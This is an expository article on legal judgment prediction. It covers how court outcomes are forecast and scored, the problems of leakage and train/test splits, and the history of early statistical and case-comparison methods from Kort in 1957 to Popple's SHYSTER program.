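# Legal judgment prediction: forecasting court decisions with formulas, statistics and machine learning

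## What it means to predict a court decision, and how predictions are scored

Legal judgment prediction is the attempt to forecast by computation how a court will decide a case, or some part of the decision, such as one judge's vote, the charge or the length of a sentence. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1950s, but the idea of predicting court decisions is older than the computer. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, discussed it in his speech *The Path of the Law*, which he gave on 8 January 1897 at the dedication of a new home for the Boston University School of Law, according to When and Where in Boston. Holmes said that by the law he meant the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

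Holmes started with why people pay lawyers. Judges can call on the whole power of the state, and clients want to know when that power is likely to be used against them. He proposed looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail. To such a person, a legal duty is just a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a centenary lecture on the speech, calls this the prediction theory of law, and *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody* names Holmes as its pioneer.

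If Holmes was right, forecasting rulings is the ordinary work of a lawyer. He thought it a fallacy that anyone could work out a legal system from axioms, like mathematics, and he expected the future to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". So counting past decisions looked like a proper way to forecast new ones.

The theory describes lawyers' work better than judges' work, because a judge who wonders what the law requires is hardly trying to guess her own ruling. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, hesitate to call even a lawyer's advice a prediction. Lawyers warn that the law might change or that the court might not accept the client's account, and they rarely give a bare "win or lose" or a percentage, whereas a computer model usually has to give one or the other.

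### What there is to predict

The simplest prediction target is the outcome of an appeal. The party that lost in a lower court asks a higher court to review the decision, and the higher court can affirm it (leave it standing) or reverse it. Some rulings are mixed, such as a partial reversal, and researchers must either count these as one of the two outcomes or exclude them.

When several judges decide a case together, each judge's vote can be predicted separately. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, predict the vote of every justice on the US Supreme Court, then predict a reversal if most of those votes favour reversing. Accuracy on votes can differ from accuracy on cases, because a model can get two of nine votes wrong and still predict the outcome correctly, while one wrong vote in a 5–4 decision can make the predicted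 outcome wrong.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, whose numbered articles each protect some right. Article 3, for instance, forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. Researchers may ask a model for one answer per case, violation or no violation, or for one per article. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes the second version, in which the model gives a 1 to each article that the state has breached and a 0 to every other article. The paper criticizes this scheme because a 0 can mean either that the court rejected a claim under that article or that the applicant never made one.

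Criminal cases can require several predictions. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) describes a Chinese competition in which contestants received a description of the facts and had to predict the relevant articles of law, the charges on which the court convicted the defendant, and the prison term in whole months. Predicting articles and charges are multi-label tasks because one case can involve several of each. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023) treats predicting the prison term as regression, the prediction of a number, while *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) also allows treating it as a choice among categories. If those categories are ranges of sentences, a prediction that misses by one month but falls in the wrong range is scored the same as one that misses by ten years.

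In civil disputes, the question is usually whether the claimant, the person who brought the case, wins. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), built on UK Employment Tribunal decisions, has four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". Assigning even such simple labels takes a trained reader. The annotation rules in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) distinguish results on the merits (the substance of the claim) from those on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline. Annotators must not simply copy the tribunal's words, since "the claim is dismissed" after a full hearing means the claim failed on its merits.

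These labels don't specify which decision counts. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) observes that "outcome" may mean the first ruling or the result after all appeals, and a claimant may win the first ruling but lose in the end. Most researchers predict the ruling of one court, with a short list of possible answers. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* found that nearly all the language-model studies it gathered on legal judgment prediction framed the task as classification, typically into two verdicts such as guilty and not guilty.

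### Features, training and testing

Holmes remarked that a lawyer does not mention the white hat that the client wore when making a contract, because the courts will act the same way regardless of the hat. Anyone who builds a prediction model must likewise choose which properties of a case to use as input, and these are called features. Some features are coded facts, which a person has read from the record and entered as numbers or yes/no values, such as which lower court decided the case or whether the claimant had a lawyer. Others come straight from text. The simplest kind is the n-gram, a sequence of one or more neighbouring words, and a model can use which n-grams occur in a document and how often.

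The researcher then divides the cases into a training set and a test set, which is held back from training. A program adjusts the weight of each feature until the model reproduces the outcomes (the labels) of the training cases well. This is weak evidence that the model can predict other cases, because a model with enough features can memorise its training cases. So the researcher runs the model on the test set without the labels and counts how often its answers match the courts' decisions.

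The choice of test set matters a good deal. In a random split, the researcher shuffles all the cases and holds back, say, a fifth of them for testing. A model may then learn from 2018 rulings and be tested on a case from 2012, an advantage no real forecaster has. Courts also decide batches of very similar complaints, and shuffling can put one complaint in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set. In a temporal split, every training case was over before the court decided any test case, which removes the first problem and much of the second. It also exposes the model to change. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, note that courts reinterpret the law and that changing societies produce new kinds of dispute, neither of which a model can learn from older cases.

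### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

In machine learning, "prediction" commonly means assigning a label to an item, even if the label describes an event long past, but lawyers take the word to refer to the future. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, split the field's work into three tasks, which they call outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation and outcome forecasting.

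Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. This is trivial when a court publishes the result as a separate data field or uses a fixed formula in the last paragraph, but harder when judges write freely. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, tried to identify which landlord-tenant cases ended in eviction. Their simplest program searched the decision section, or the last 2,500 characters if the judgment had no marked decision section, for the Dutch words for cancellation, eviction and leaving. If it found none of them, it recorded that the tenant stayed. A program of this kind misreads a sentence such as "at this point, eviction is not necessary", because it detects the keyword but not the negation. It also needs the finished judgment, so it can't be used to advise a tenant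 before the hearing, but it is useful for compiling statistics and producing the labels that other models need.

Categorisation starts from the same document but withholds the part that gives the result. Typically the model receives the judgment's facts section and has to sort the case into "violation" or "no violation". This can show which circumstances go together with which results. But the judges write that section as part of the judgment, so a lawyer advising a client before the hearing does not have it. Medvedeva and McBride explain that, before the judges write it, each side revises its story to answer the other's, witnesses change their accounts at the hearing, and the court decides whom to believe. The court then sets out only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant.

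Forecasting means predicting from material that existed before the decision. The European Court of Human Rights publishes some of this material. When it wants a government's reply to a complaint, it issues a document called a communicated case, which summarises the facts as the applicant describes them and puts questions to the state. In June 2014, for example, it asked Hungary whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants in one case to inhuman or degrading treatment. Judgment often follows only years later, so a prediction based on the communicated case is a real forecast. Someone still deciding whether to complain to the court has no communicated case, so a test that is fair for a law firm in mid-case may be unfair for a person who has not yet filed.

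Identification and categorisation are both forms of outcome classification, which means recovering an outcome from text written after the decision. The problem with presenting classification as forecasting is leakage, where the input contains information that reveals the outcome and that nobody would have had in advance. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, compare it to teaching to the test, because the text of a judgment contains the verdict. Medvedeva and McBride, whose survey Kapoor and colleagues are summarising, mostly describe a subtler form, in which the researcher has removed the verdict but the selection of facts still hints at it.

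*The CLC-UKET Dataset* keeps the word "prediction" despite the stricter vocabulary, because its input consists only of facts and claims, without explicit information about the result. This seems too generous for anyone who wants to know how a pending case will end. Deleting the verdict does not help much if the remaining facts come from someone who already knew it. A temporal split, which trains on past cases and tests on later ones, does not solve this problem either. Some of Medvedeva's own earlier work used such a split, but Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues class it as classification because the text of the later cases also dated from after the decision.

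Coded facts can leak too. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of a column headed "value of the claim". It could hold the sum the claimant first asked for, which is known from the start, or the sum established during the proceedings, which is not. Under their rule, a researcher may train a model on old judgments or anything else, provided that the test uses only what was available before the decision. The safest design they know of is to collect material on pending cases, record the model's predictions, and wait for the court to decide.

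### Scores

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Of the 912 Dutch eviction judgments that Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues labelled, 620 ended in eviction, so a program that always answered "eviction" would be right 68% of the time.

The baseline also depends on which cases a researcher includes. According to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed 37,289 applications in 2020 for failing its admissibility criteria (many people apply too late, for instance), while 1,901 went on to a decision by a panel of judges. Predicting dismissal for every application would have been right about 95% of the time, but useless for the cases that reached a panel.

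Other scores look at each outcome separately. Take "reversed" as the outcome of interest. A true positive is a reversal that the model predicted, a false positive is a predicted reversal that turned out to be an affirmance, and a false negative is a reversal that the model missed. From these counts come three measures:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives). Of the cases that the model called reversals, how many were?
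- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Of the actual reversals, how many did the model find?
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This average stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot make up for terrible recall with perfect precision.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of each outcome's F1 score, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

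Suppose a court hears 100 appeals, reverses 70 and affirms 30. One program always answers "reversed". A second program reads the cases and correctly predicts 50 of the 70 reversals and 20 of the 30 affirmances. In total, it has predicted 60 reversals and 40 affirmances.

| | Always "reversed" | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Reversals: precision, recall | 0.70, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.71 |
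| Reversals: F1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Affirmances: precision, recall | none predicted, 0 | 0.50, 0.67 |
| Affirmances: F1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The two programs have the same accuracy, and the second has not beaten the majority baseline. The second has a higher macro-F1 because the first never correctly identifies an affirmance. Whether the second is more useful depends on the user. A lawyer using it should know that half of its predictions of "affirmed" are wrong.

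Two other measures are common enough to cause confusion. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each outcome in proportion to how common that outcome is. Constant guessing scores 0.58 on this measure and the second program 0.71, a narrower gap than on macro-F1. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells of the count into a number between −1 and 1. Constant guessing scores 0 by convention, and the second program scores about 0.36. The same set of answers can therefore have a macro-F1 of 0.67, a weighted F1 of 0.71 and a coefficient of 0.36, so scores from different studies can be compared only after checking which measure each study used.

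None of these measures accounts for the confidence of a prediction. A client deciding whether to settle would rather have a probability than a yes-or-no prediction, and scoring probabilities requires a different measure. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of reversal and the outcome, counted as 1 for a reversal and 0 for an affirmance. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

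In the example, a forecaster who gives every appeal a 70% chance of reversal scores 0.21. Suppose the second program gives an 83% chance of reversal to the cases it predicted would be reversed and a 50% chance to those it predicted would be affirmed, which are the rates at which the court reversed them. Its score improves to 0.18. If it gives 99% and 1% instead, its score worsens to 0.29, which is worse than if it gave every appeal a 50% chance, although the program's accuracy is still 70%.

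The overconfident version lacks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the outcomes given a 70% chance should happen. The forecaster who said 70% for every appeal was perfectly calibrated but could not tell one appeal from another. Checking calibration also takes many cases. If a well-calibrated model gives each of ten appeals a 70% chance of reversal, there is still roughly a 15% chance that the court will reverse five or fewer.

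## Weighing facts by formula, 1957 to 1965

Holmes expected the study of law to pass to people who knew statistics. Sixty years after his speech, Fred Kort, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, made the pioneering attempt to predict a court's decisions with a formula. *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (Kort, 1957) covered one narrow subject of US Supreme Court cases, the right to counsel, which is a criminal defendant's right to a lawyer. The defendants in these cases had gone without a lawyer for at least part of their state court proceedings. After they were convicted, they petitioned the Supreme Court to set the conviction aside.

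### Kort's formula

The rule on appointed lawyers came from *Betts v. Brady* (1942). Smith Betts, a Maryland farm worker charged with robbery, could not afford a lawyer and asked the judge to appoint one. The judge refused because the county paid for lawyers only in murder and rape cases. The Supreme Court upheld Betts's conviction. It held that states had to give a poor defendant a lawyer only if the trial would otherwise be fundamentally unfair, and that courts had to judge this from all the circumstances. These could include the defendant's youth or lack of schooling, the gravity of the charge and the judge's conduct. The Court did not explain how to weigh them against each other.

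Most legal commentators came to see the resulting decisions as almost arbitrary, according to Hans Baade's *Foreword* (1963) to a symposium on the new methods. Kort thought the decisions followed a pattern. He used only the votes and the facts that the justices had emphasised in their opinions, and ignored the Court's legal reasoning and the identity of the justices. Twenty-five justices had held the nine seats over the quarter century he covered, but he judged that the changes had made no decisive difference.

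Kort called the relevant facts pivotal factors. They included the defendant's youth, coercion to plead guilty, a charge that carried the death penalty, and the absence of a lawyer at various stages. He then gave each factor a number in several steps:

1. He derived a preliminary value from the justices' votes in a case where the factor appeared, normally one that the petitioner had won. One factor appeared only in lost cases, so there he used the case with the most dissenting votes for the petitioner.
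2. Most of these values were fractions below 1. He took the square root and multiplied it by 10, which made them larger.
3. Other factors in the same case had presumably helped to win the votes, so he made a deduction for them. He added up their preliminary values, squared the total and divided it by 10.
4. He added a constant, which had to be at least 5, because with anything smaller one case, *De Meerleer v. Michigan*, produced negative numbers.

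In an invented example, a factor has a preliminary value of 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, which is multiplied by 10 to give 6. If the other factors in the case total 3, the deduction is 0.9, which leaves 5.1, and adding the constant gives 10.1. The square root and the constant have no legal meaning. Kort said he used them largely to avoid negative values.

Predicting a new case is then a matter of addition. In another invented example, a court counts four facts: the petitioner is young (5 points), faces the death penalty (3), was under pressure to plead guilty (2) and has never been in court before (1). The petitioner wins with 6 points or more. A young petitioner who was under pressure to plead guilty has 7 points, so the formula predicts a win. An older petitioner who faces the death penalty and has never been in court before has 4 points, so the formula predicts a loss.

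Kort wanted to derive numerical weights for the facts from some of the decided cases and then use them to predict the rest correctly. This properly separated training cases from test cases, which many of his successors failed to do. But his method classified outcomes rather than forecasting them, because it relied on the facts the justices chose to emphasise, which a lawyer preparing a petition doesn't yet know.

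### More weights than cases

In *The Mathematical Analysis of Supreme Court Decisions*, the economist Franklin Fisher (1958) accepted the use of mathematics to study courts but worried that bad mathematics would discredit the idea and reassure people who preferred impressions. Kort sent him the list of factors in each case, and Fisher reworked the problem.

Fisher began by restating the formula. Each factor is a variable, 1 if it is present in a case and 0 if it isn't. Each has a weight, and the petitioner wins if the weights of the factors present add up to more than some constant. Dividing everything by that constant sets the threshold to 1 without changing any outcome. With only two factors, each case can be plotted as a point on a graph, and the weights define a straight line with the petitioner's wins on one side and losses on the other. Fisher showed that if the Court was consistent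 in a fairly undemanding sense, some such boundary would separate its decisions perfectly, whatever the number of factors. Finding a formula that fits is therefore not much of a discovery.

Fisher's main objection was that Kort's data could not determine which line was the right one. Kort had derived his weights from fourteen cases, which can fix at most fourteen weights, and Fisher calculated that Kort must have guessed at least twelve of his. This is consistent with a later count by the political scientist Sidney Ulmer, whose *Quantitative Analysis of Judicial Processes* (1963) reports 26 facts in one of Kort's analyses, twelve more than the number of cases.

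Suppose the invented court has decided three cases on four facts, and two different sets of weights fit all three decisions. The first set is the one above. The second gives 2 points for youth, 4 for the death penalty, 2 for pressure to plead guilty and 1 for inexperience, with the same threshold of 6.

| Invented case | First weights | Second weights | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, death penalty | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Petitioner wins |
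| Pressure to plead, inexperienced | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Petitioner loses |
| Death penalty, inexperienced | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Petitioner loses |
| New case: young, pressure to plead | 5 + 2 = 7, win | 2 + 2 = 4, loss | Not yet decided |

Both formulas have a perfect record, and they disagree about the next case. Nothing in the past decisions favours one over the other.

Some of Kort's weights could not have been determined even with more cases. Four of his factors described the seriousness of the punishment, and every case had exactly one of the four. Nobody can isolate the effect of such a factor, because removing it means replacing it with one of the other three. Fisher advised giving the factor for the mildest punishment a weight of zero and measuring the others against it.

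Fisher also ran the procedure backwards. A sound method should have worked equally well in both directions, but the backwards version got at least two cases wrong. He reported in a footnote that giving every factor the same weight did just as well. This seems to me his most damaging result, because it suggests that the square roots and constants added little to a plain count of the facts in the petitioner's favour.

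Fisher also suspected that Kort had reached the formula after trying simpler ones on the data, which only Kort could confirm. If those data included the test cases, then the test cases had helped to choose the formula and could no longer test it. The coding of the facts was also open to dispute. Kort had recorded a "jurisdictional issue" only in *Rice v. Olson*, although the Court had dismissed *White v. Ragen* for lack of jurisdiction.

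In *Reply to Fisher's Mathematical Analysis of Supreme Court Decisions*, Kort (1958) answered that his formula was an approximation, and that he had never called it perfect, called it the only one, or claimed that it would extend to other areas of constitutional law. He claimed only that "so far, it works". He had wanted to show that the Court's decisions were consistent in ways denied by people who treated every case as unique.

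This is a fair defence of the claim that there was a pattern, but it does not help much with prediction, because the second set of weights in the table also works so far.

### Equations and logic

Kort was already changing his method, working with the mathematician Elliot Wolk to apply simultaneous equations to all the right-to-counsel cases, which numbered thirty by 1958. Each decided case supplies one equation, in which the unknown weights of the facts present must add up to a number that represents the result. When there are more cases than facts, usually no set of weights satisfies every equation, so the researcher chooses the set with the smallest total squared error. This method, regression, replaces Kort's square roots and constants with a standard rule that anyone can check.

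Thirty cases are still very few for 26 facts. By 1961 Kort was also using factor analysis, which merges facts that tend to occur together into a smaller number of variables. He applied it to cases on workers' compensation and involuntary confessions as well as the right to counsel. Ulmer complained that the method had become too complex for a practising lawyer and would not necessarily predict any better.

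Reed Lawlor, of Los Angeles, suggested a different approach using Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Kort adopted it alongside simultaneous equations in a 1963 article. A Boolean rule states which combinations of facts are enough to win, without giving any fact a number. Some of these rules cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Suppose a petitioner wins if he is young and illiterate, or if he faces the death penalty and was under pressure to plead guilty, but loses with any other pair of these facts. Each winning pair must reach the threshold, so the four weights together must total at least twice the threshold. But youth with the death penalty loses, and so does illiteracy with pressure to plead. Those two pairs contain the same four weights, so the total must also be less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

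The logical approach also lacks data, because twenty-six yes-or-no facts can combine in about 67 million ways and the Court had ruled on only thirty of them. To predict new cases from decided ones, Lawlor needed assumptions about how facts affect outcomes. *Axioms of Fact Polarization and Fact Ranking* (Lawlor, 1969) connected these assumptions with *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow their earlier decisions. If a fact always favours the same side, a petitioner with the same facts as an earlier winner, plus another favourable one, should also win. If the facts can also be ranked by strength, the petitioner should still win when a stronger favourable fact replaces a weaker one. A computer can compare a new case with every precedent in this way.

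Fisher had noticed that the effects of facts might not simply add together. He thought that youth and illiteracy, besides counting in their own right, probably made the justices care more about missing safeguards, but he did not expect this to matter in practice. Kort (1968), in *A Nonlinear Model for the Analysis of Judicial Decisions*, later used faster computers to look for such combinations, but maintained that the simple sums had given acceptable approximations.

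### Ulmer's discriminant function

Fisher had recommended discriminant analysis, a method that biologists first used to classify specimens. It finds the weights that best separate two known groups. Ulmer tried it on nineteen federal cases that the Supreme Court decided between 1942 and 1962. In each case, officers had searched without a search warrant, and the Court had to decide whether the search was reasonable.

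The score for each case is D = A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + Aₘxₘ, where each x stands for a fact and each A for its weight. The weights come from a set of equations, one per fact. The first is:

N z d₁ = A₁Σx₁² + A₂Σx₁x₂ + … + AₘΣx₁xₘ

On the left, N is the number of cases, d₁ is the difference between the average value of the first fact in cases the defendant won and in cases he lost, and z depends on how evenly the cases divide between wins and losses. A fact that is common among wins and rare among losses tends to get a large weight. The sums on the right measure how often facts occur together, so the weight is split between two facts that usually appear together.

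Ulmer identified twenty relevant facts and kept four: the officers searched living quarters (x₁), they had no arrest warrant (x₂), state officers took part (x₃), and there was forcible entry or trespass (x₄). He scored each fact by its correlation with a decision for the defendant and obtained:

D = 0.1909x₁ + 1.2722x₂ + 0.0262x₃ + 1.2579x₄

This classified eighteen of the nineteen cases (95%) correctly. The defendant had won ten of the nineteen, so the majority baseline was 53%.

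The result is less impressive than it looks, because the same nineteen cases had supplied both the weights and the initial scores. There are also 4,845 ways to choose four facts out of twenty, so a researcher who chooses by trial and error, as Ulmer thought necessary, has a good chance of finding a set that fits well by luck. Lee Loevinger (1961), in *Jurimetrics*, had used the word "postdiction" for applying an analysis to past events, and held that the only objective way to validate such an analysis was to extend it to an unknown case. Ulmer had one such case, *Wong Sun v. United States*, which the Court decided after he wrote the article. The equation gave the right answer, but a random guess would have had a 50 percent chance of doing the same.

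Ulmer called his example simplified and experimental, and he listed unanswered questions, including how to decide which facts were relevant and how many to use. Two researchers might read the same opinions and list different facts, so he suggested letting a panel choose them. There was also a hint that a method could work on one group of cases and fail on a related group. When Glendon Schubert, another political scientist, applied a version of Kort's first method to search-and-seizure cases from 1937 to 1957, the facts separated wins from losses in federal cases but not in state cases.

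### Nagel's larger samples

Stuart Nagel, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, used many more cases. His *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively* (1965) compared correlation, regression and discriminant analysis on 149 civil liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided from 1956 through 1960.

Correlation is the easiest method to do by hand. The researcher measures how closely each fact, taken separately, goes with winning and uses that as its weight. Kort objected that this treats the facts as independent. If poor defendants are usually also illiterate, the method counts much the same disadvantage twice. Ulmer replied that nobody had shown the assumption to be groundless, and that Nagel's method had separated his own nineteen cases perfectly when he used all twenty facts. This is weak support because there were more facts than cases. Regression and discriminant analysis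 estimate the weights together and so allow for the overlap. When there are only two possible outcomes, they give weights in the same proportions, so the choice between them matters less than one might expect from their different names.

A year later, *Judicial Prediction and Analysis From Empirical Probability Tables* (Nagel, 1966) demonstrated a method that a lawyer could carry out with index cards. Nagel took 137 international-law disputes involving the United States from four casebooks. He sorted them by seven characteristics, such as the kind of court and the main body of law, and calculated how often the United States had won in each category. It won 85% of the 53 cases in which American domestic law was the main law applied. A case's score is the sum of the seven percentages that apply to it.

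Nagel's example was a creditor's suit in Switzerland in 1949 to stop the United States and its allies from confiscating the Swiss assets of the German company I. G. Farben. The seven rates were 0.25, 0, 0.33, 0.61, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.73, for a total score of 3.27. The United States lost this case and won only 22% of the 18 cases with the lowest scores, from 3.27 to 4.17. It won all 20 cases with scores above 5.04.

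However, the I. G. Farben case seems to have been one of the 137, since its score exactly matches the lowest in the table. If so, its loss had already lowered the percentages used to predict it. Nagel also multiplied each percentage by a discriminant weight. With the best possible cut-off, the weighted scores put 105 of the 137 cases, or 77%, on the correct side. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right in 65%. The unweighted scores also made 32 errors. Fisher had similarly found that equal weights did as well as elaborate ones with Kort's factors.

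Most of this early work ignored the majority baseline, but Nagel discussed it and remarked that always predicting the most common result explains nothing. He meant his own tables partly to explain outcomes, and he concluded that the United States did better at home and when it took the more liberal side.

### Lawyers respond

Loevinger coined the word "jurimetrics" in 1949 for the scientific investigation of legal problems, and by 1961 he headed the Antitrust Division at the US Department of Justice. He told a committee of the American Bar Association that lawyers might one day reduce a case to a set of factors, use past cases to assign numbers to them, and have a computer find the closest precedents. The result would be a probability, and he did not expect "law machines" that gave automatic answers.

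He also thought researchers were working on the wrong stage of a case. An appeal court takes the facts as settled, while most of a lawyer's uncertainty is about what the facts will turn out to be. By his rough estimate, fewer than a quarter of potential lawsuits led to a filing, about a fifth of those reached trial, and fewer than a tenth of the trials ended in a judgment and an appeal. Predicting appeals was therefore relevant to less than 0.5% of the disputes brought to lawyers.

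Other lawyers were hostile. In November 1962 Frederick Bernays Wiener, a very successful appellate advocate, published "Decision Prediction by Computers: Nonsense Cubed—and Worse" in the *American Bar Association Journal*. He was particularly angry about a list of 45 facts that had supposedly determined the Court's right-to-counsel decisions. One was that the case came from Alabama, and he called the suggestion that this had any weight "the sleaziest kind of ad hominem dig".

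Ulmer answered that Wiener's feelings were irrelevant. Whether a case's Alabama origin influenced the Court was an empirical question, he argued, and the test was whether including it helped to predict outcomes correctly. Ulmer was partly right, but Wiener had found a real weakness, though he complained mostly about manners. A fact can help predict decisions without influencing the justices. If Alabama courts denied defendants a fair hearing more often than other courts did, the Supreme Court would reverse more Alabama convictions even if the justices never looked at the name of the state. A few dozen decisions were also too few to establish the separate influence of each of 45 facts, for the reason Fisher had given.

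Ulmer's reply appeared in *Jurimetrics*, the winter 1963 issue of Duke University's law journal *Law and Contemporary Problems*, which also carried Kort's article on equations and Boolean algebra. Baade, the editor, wrote that the hundred or so American legal periodicals had neglected the subject so thoroughly that one might suspect a conspiracy of silence. Harris reports in *Judicial Decision Making and Computers* (1967) that a national conference on jurimetrics followed at Yale that September.

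The contributors also had to answer Fred Rodell, a law professor who predicted without any formula. Eleven days before the Court ruled in *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 case about unequal voting districts, Rodell had published a forecast of each justice's vote, and seven of the eight votes cast went as he expected. Ulmer admitted that this was impressive but objected that nobody else could repeat it, because Rodell relied on his own sense of the justices' personalities. Unlike the formulas' results, however, Rodell's forecast was in print before the decision.

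### *Gideon v. Wainwright*

In March 1963, while Baade was editing the symposium, the Supreme Court abolished the rule that Kort and Lawlor had studied. Clarence Gideon had asked for a lawyer at his Florida trial for breaking into a pool hall, and the judge had refused. Gideon did not claim to be unusually young or illiterate or to have any of the other special disadvantages that *Betts* required. The Court ruled for him unanimously and overruled *Betts*. States now had to provide a lawyer for any defendant in a serious criminal case who could not afford one.

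The facts in the formulas stopped mattering immediately after *Gideon*. Fisher had mentioned in a footnote that a petitioner might win with none of the listed factors present. He set this possibility aside as trivial because the threshold would then be zero and any positive weights would predict perfectly, but *Gideon* made it roughly the law.

A formula based on earlier decisions could not have predicted that the Court would overrule *Betts*, however many decisions it used, because all of them applied the old rule or something close to it. But there were signs outside the coded facts. When the Court agreed to hear Gideon's case, it asked both sides to argue whether it should reconsider *Betts*. Twenty-two state attorneys general recommended overruling it. A lawyer following the case could take these signs into account, but the formula only added up weights for facts such as youth and illiteracy.

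Kort and Lawlor had found consistent criteria in decisions that most lawyers thought arbitrary. Baade argued that if the justices had believed this research, they might have adopted those criteria as rules for future cases. He called this feedback and thought it would have led to an "ossification" of the law. Ulmer similarly wrote that a system whose every decision was predictable would probably be static and soon collapse under pressure for change.

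Baade doubted that the formulas could avoid the problem, because they may describe only the past if the law changes and are unnecessary once the law has become fixed around them. He thought that skilled advocates might continue to predict well from long practice and observation, without being able to teach others how. If the Court had followed the formulas, it would have kept considering Gideon's age and schooling, and he might well have stayed in prison.

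## Statistics and case comparison on hand-coded facts, 1974 to 2009

Kort's formula had more weights than could be estimated from a few dozen decisions. In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard avoided the problem by not estimating any weights. They looked for the decided cases that most resembled a new case and predicted the same result, much as a lawyer looks for a precedent. Statisticians had developed this technique, nearest-neighbour analysis, in the early 1950s. According to *SHYSTER* (Popple, 1993), Mackaay and Robillard were the first to try it on court decisions.

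### Predicting from the nearest case

Mackaay and Robillard used Canadian tax cases from the ten years before 1968, which Lawlor had already studied. Canada did not yet tax capital gains, so a taxpayer who had sold land at a profit, for instance, would argue that the profit was a capital gain and not business income. Mackaay and Robillard described each case by a list of attributes and measured the distance between two cases by counting the attributes that differed.

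In this invented example, a taxpayer bought land to resell it and trades in land for a living, but neither subdivided the land nor rented it out.

| Case | Bought to resell | Trades in land | Subdivided | Rented out | Distance from new case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | Yes | No | No | | Not yet decided |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Taxable |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 | Taxable |
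| C | No | No | No | Yes | 3 | Not taxable |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Not taxable |

The nearest case is A, so the method predicts that the profit is taxable. It gives every attribute equal weight, which Mackaay and Robillard thought was more reliable than using weights from a regression. Fisher and Nagel had found that equal weights did about as well as elaborate ones.

A single odd decision can change the prediction of a method that relies on the nearest case. Mackaay and Robillard therefore removed any case whose result differed from that of most of its neighbours, which they described as purifying the reference cases. Popple reports that their results compared favourably with Lawlor's on the same cases. The screening makes sense if the odd decision was a mistake, but such a decision may also be the first sign that a court has changed its mind, as *Gideon* was, and then the screening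 removes the most useful precedent.

### SHYSTER

James Popple, a computer scientist and lawyer at the Australian National University, took the idea further in a program called SHYSTER. He built on FINDER, which gave advice on who owns lost property that someone else has found. Tyree, Greenleaf and Mowbray, who developed FINDER, had noticed that there are usually too few precedents for ordinary learning algorithms, and wanted a method that would work even with fewer cases than attributes.

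Popple (1992), in *SHYSTER and the Authorization of Copyright Infringement*, tested the program on the meaning of "authorize" in Australia's Copyright Act, which forbids people to authorize an infringement but doesn't define the word. Popple worked from a textbook and the published judgments, and described ten leading cases by the answers to seven questions, such as whether the accused could have prevented the infringement. Each answer was yes, no or unknown.

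SHYSTER does weight its attributes, using a rule from FINDER. If p is the share of the leading cases in which the answer is "yes", the weight is:

w = 1 / (p(1 − p))

An attribute that divides the cases evenly gets a weight of 4, the lowest possible. If nine of the ten answers are "yes", the weight is 11.1. The distance between two cases is the sum of the weights of the attributes on which they differ.

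Giving a large weight to an attribute that hardly varies is the opposite of normal statistical practice, which treats such an attribute as nearly useless for telling cases apart. Alan Tyree defended the weighting by arguing that an expert would not have listed the attribute unless it mattered in law. The formula also does not use the outcomes of the cases, so it cannot overfit them as Fisher found Kort's work had. For the same reason, a large weight is no evidence that the attribute influenced any judge.

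In one of Popple's test cases, music was performed without a licence in a tavern. The case differed from two leading cases about hired bands on only one attribute, with a weight of 4.17. In both of those cases, the accused had authorized the infringement. The nearest case with a different result concerned a newspaper article about recording albums from the radio. It differed from the tavern case on two attributes, whether the infringer was an independent contractor and whether the accused could have prevented the infringement, which gave a distance of 4.50 + 4.76 = 9.26. SHYSTER predicted that the tavern's proprietor had authorized the infringement, as the Federal Court of Australia had held.

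It was less clear-cut than those distances suggest. SHYSTER also compares the new case with the average of the cases for each result, and here the average for cases without authorization was nearer than the average for cases with it. The program ignores this warning when an actual case is nearer than either average.

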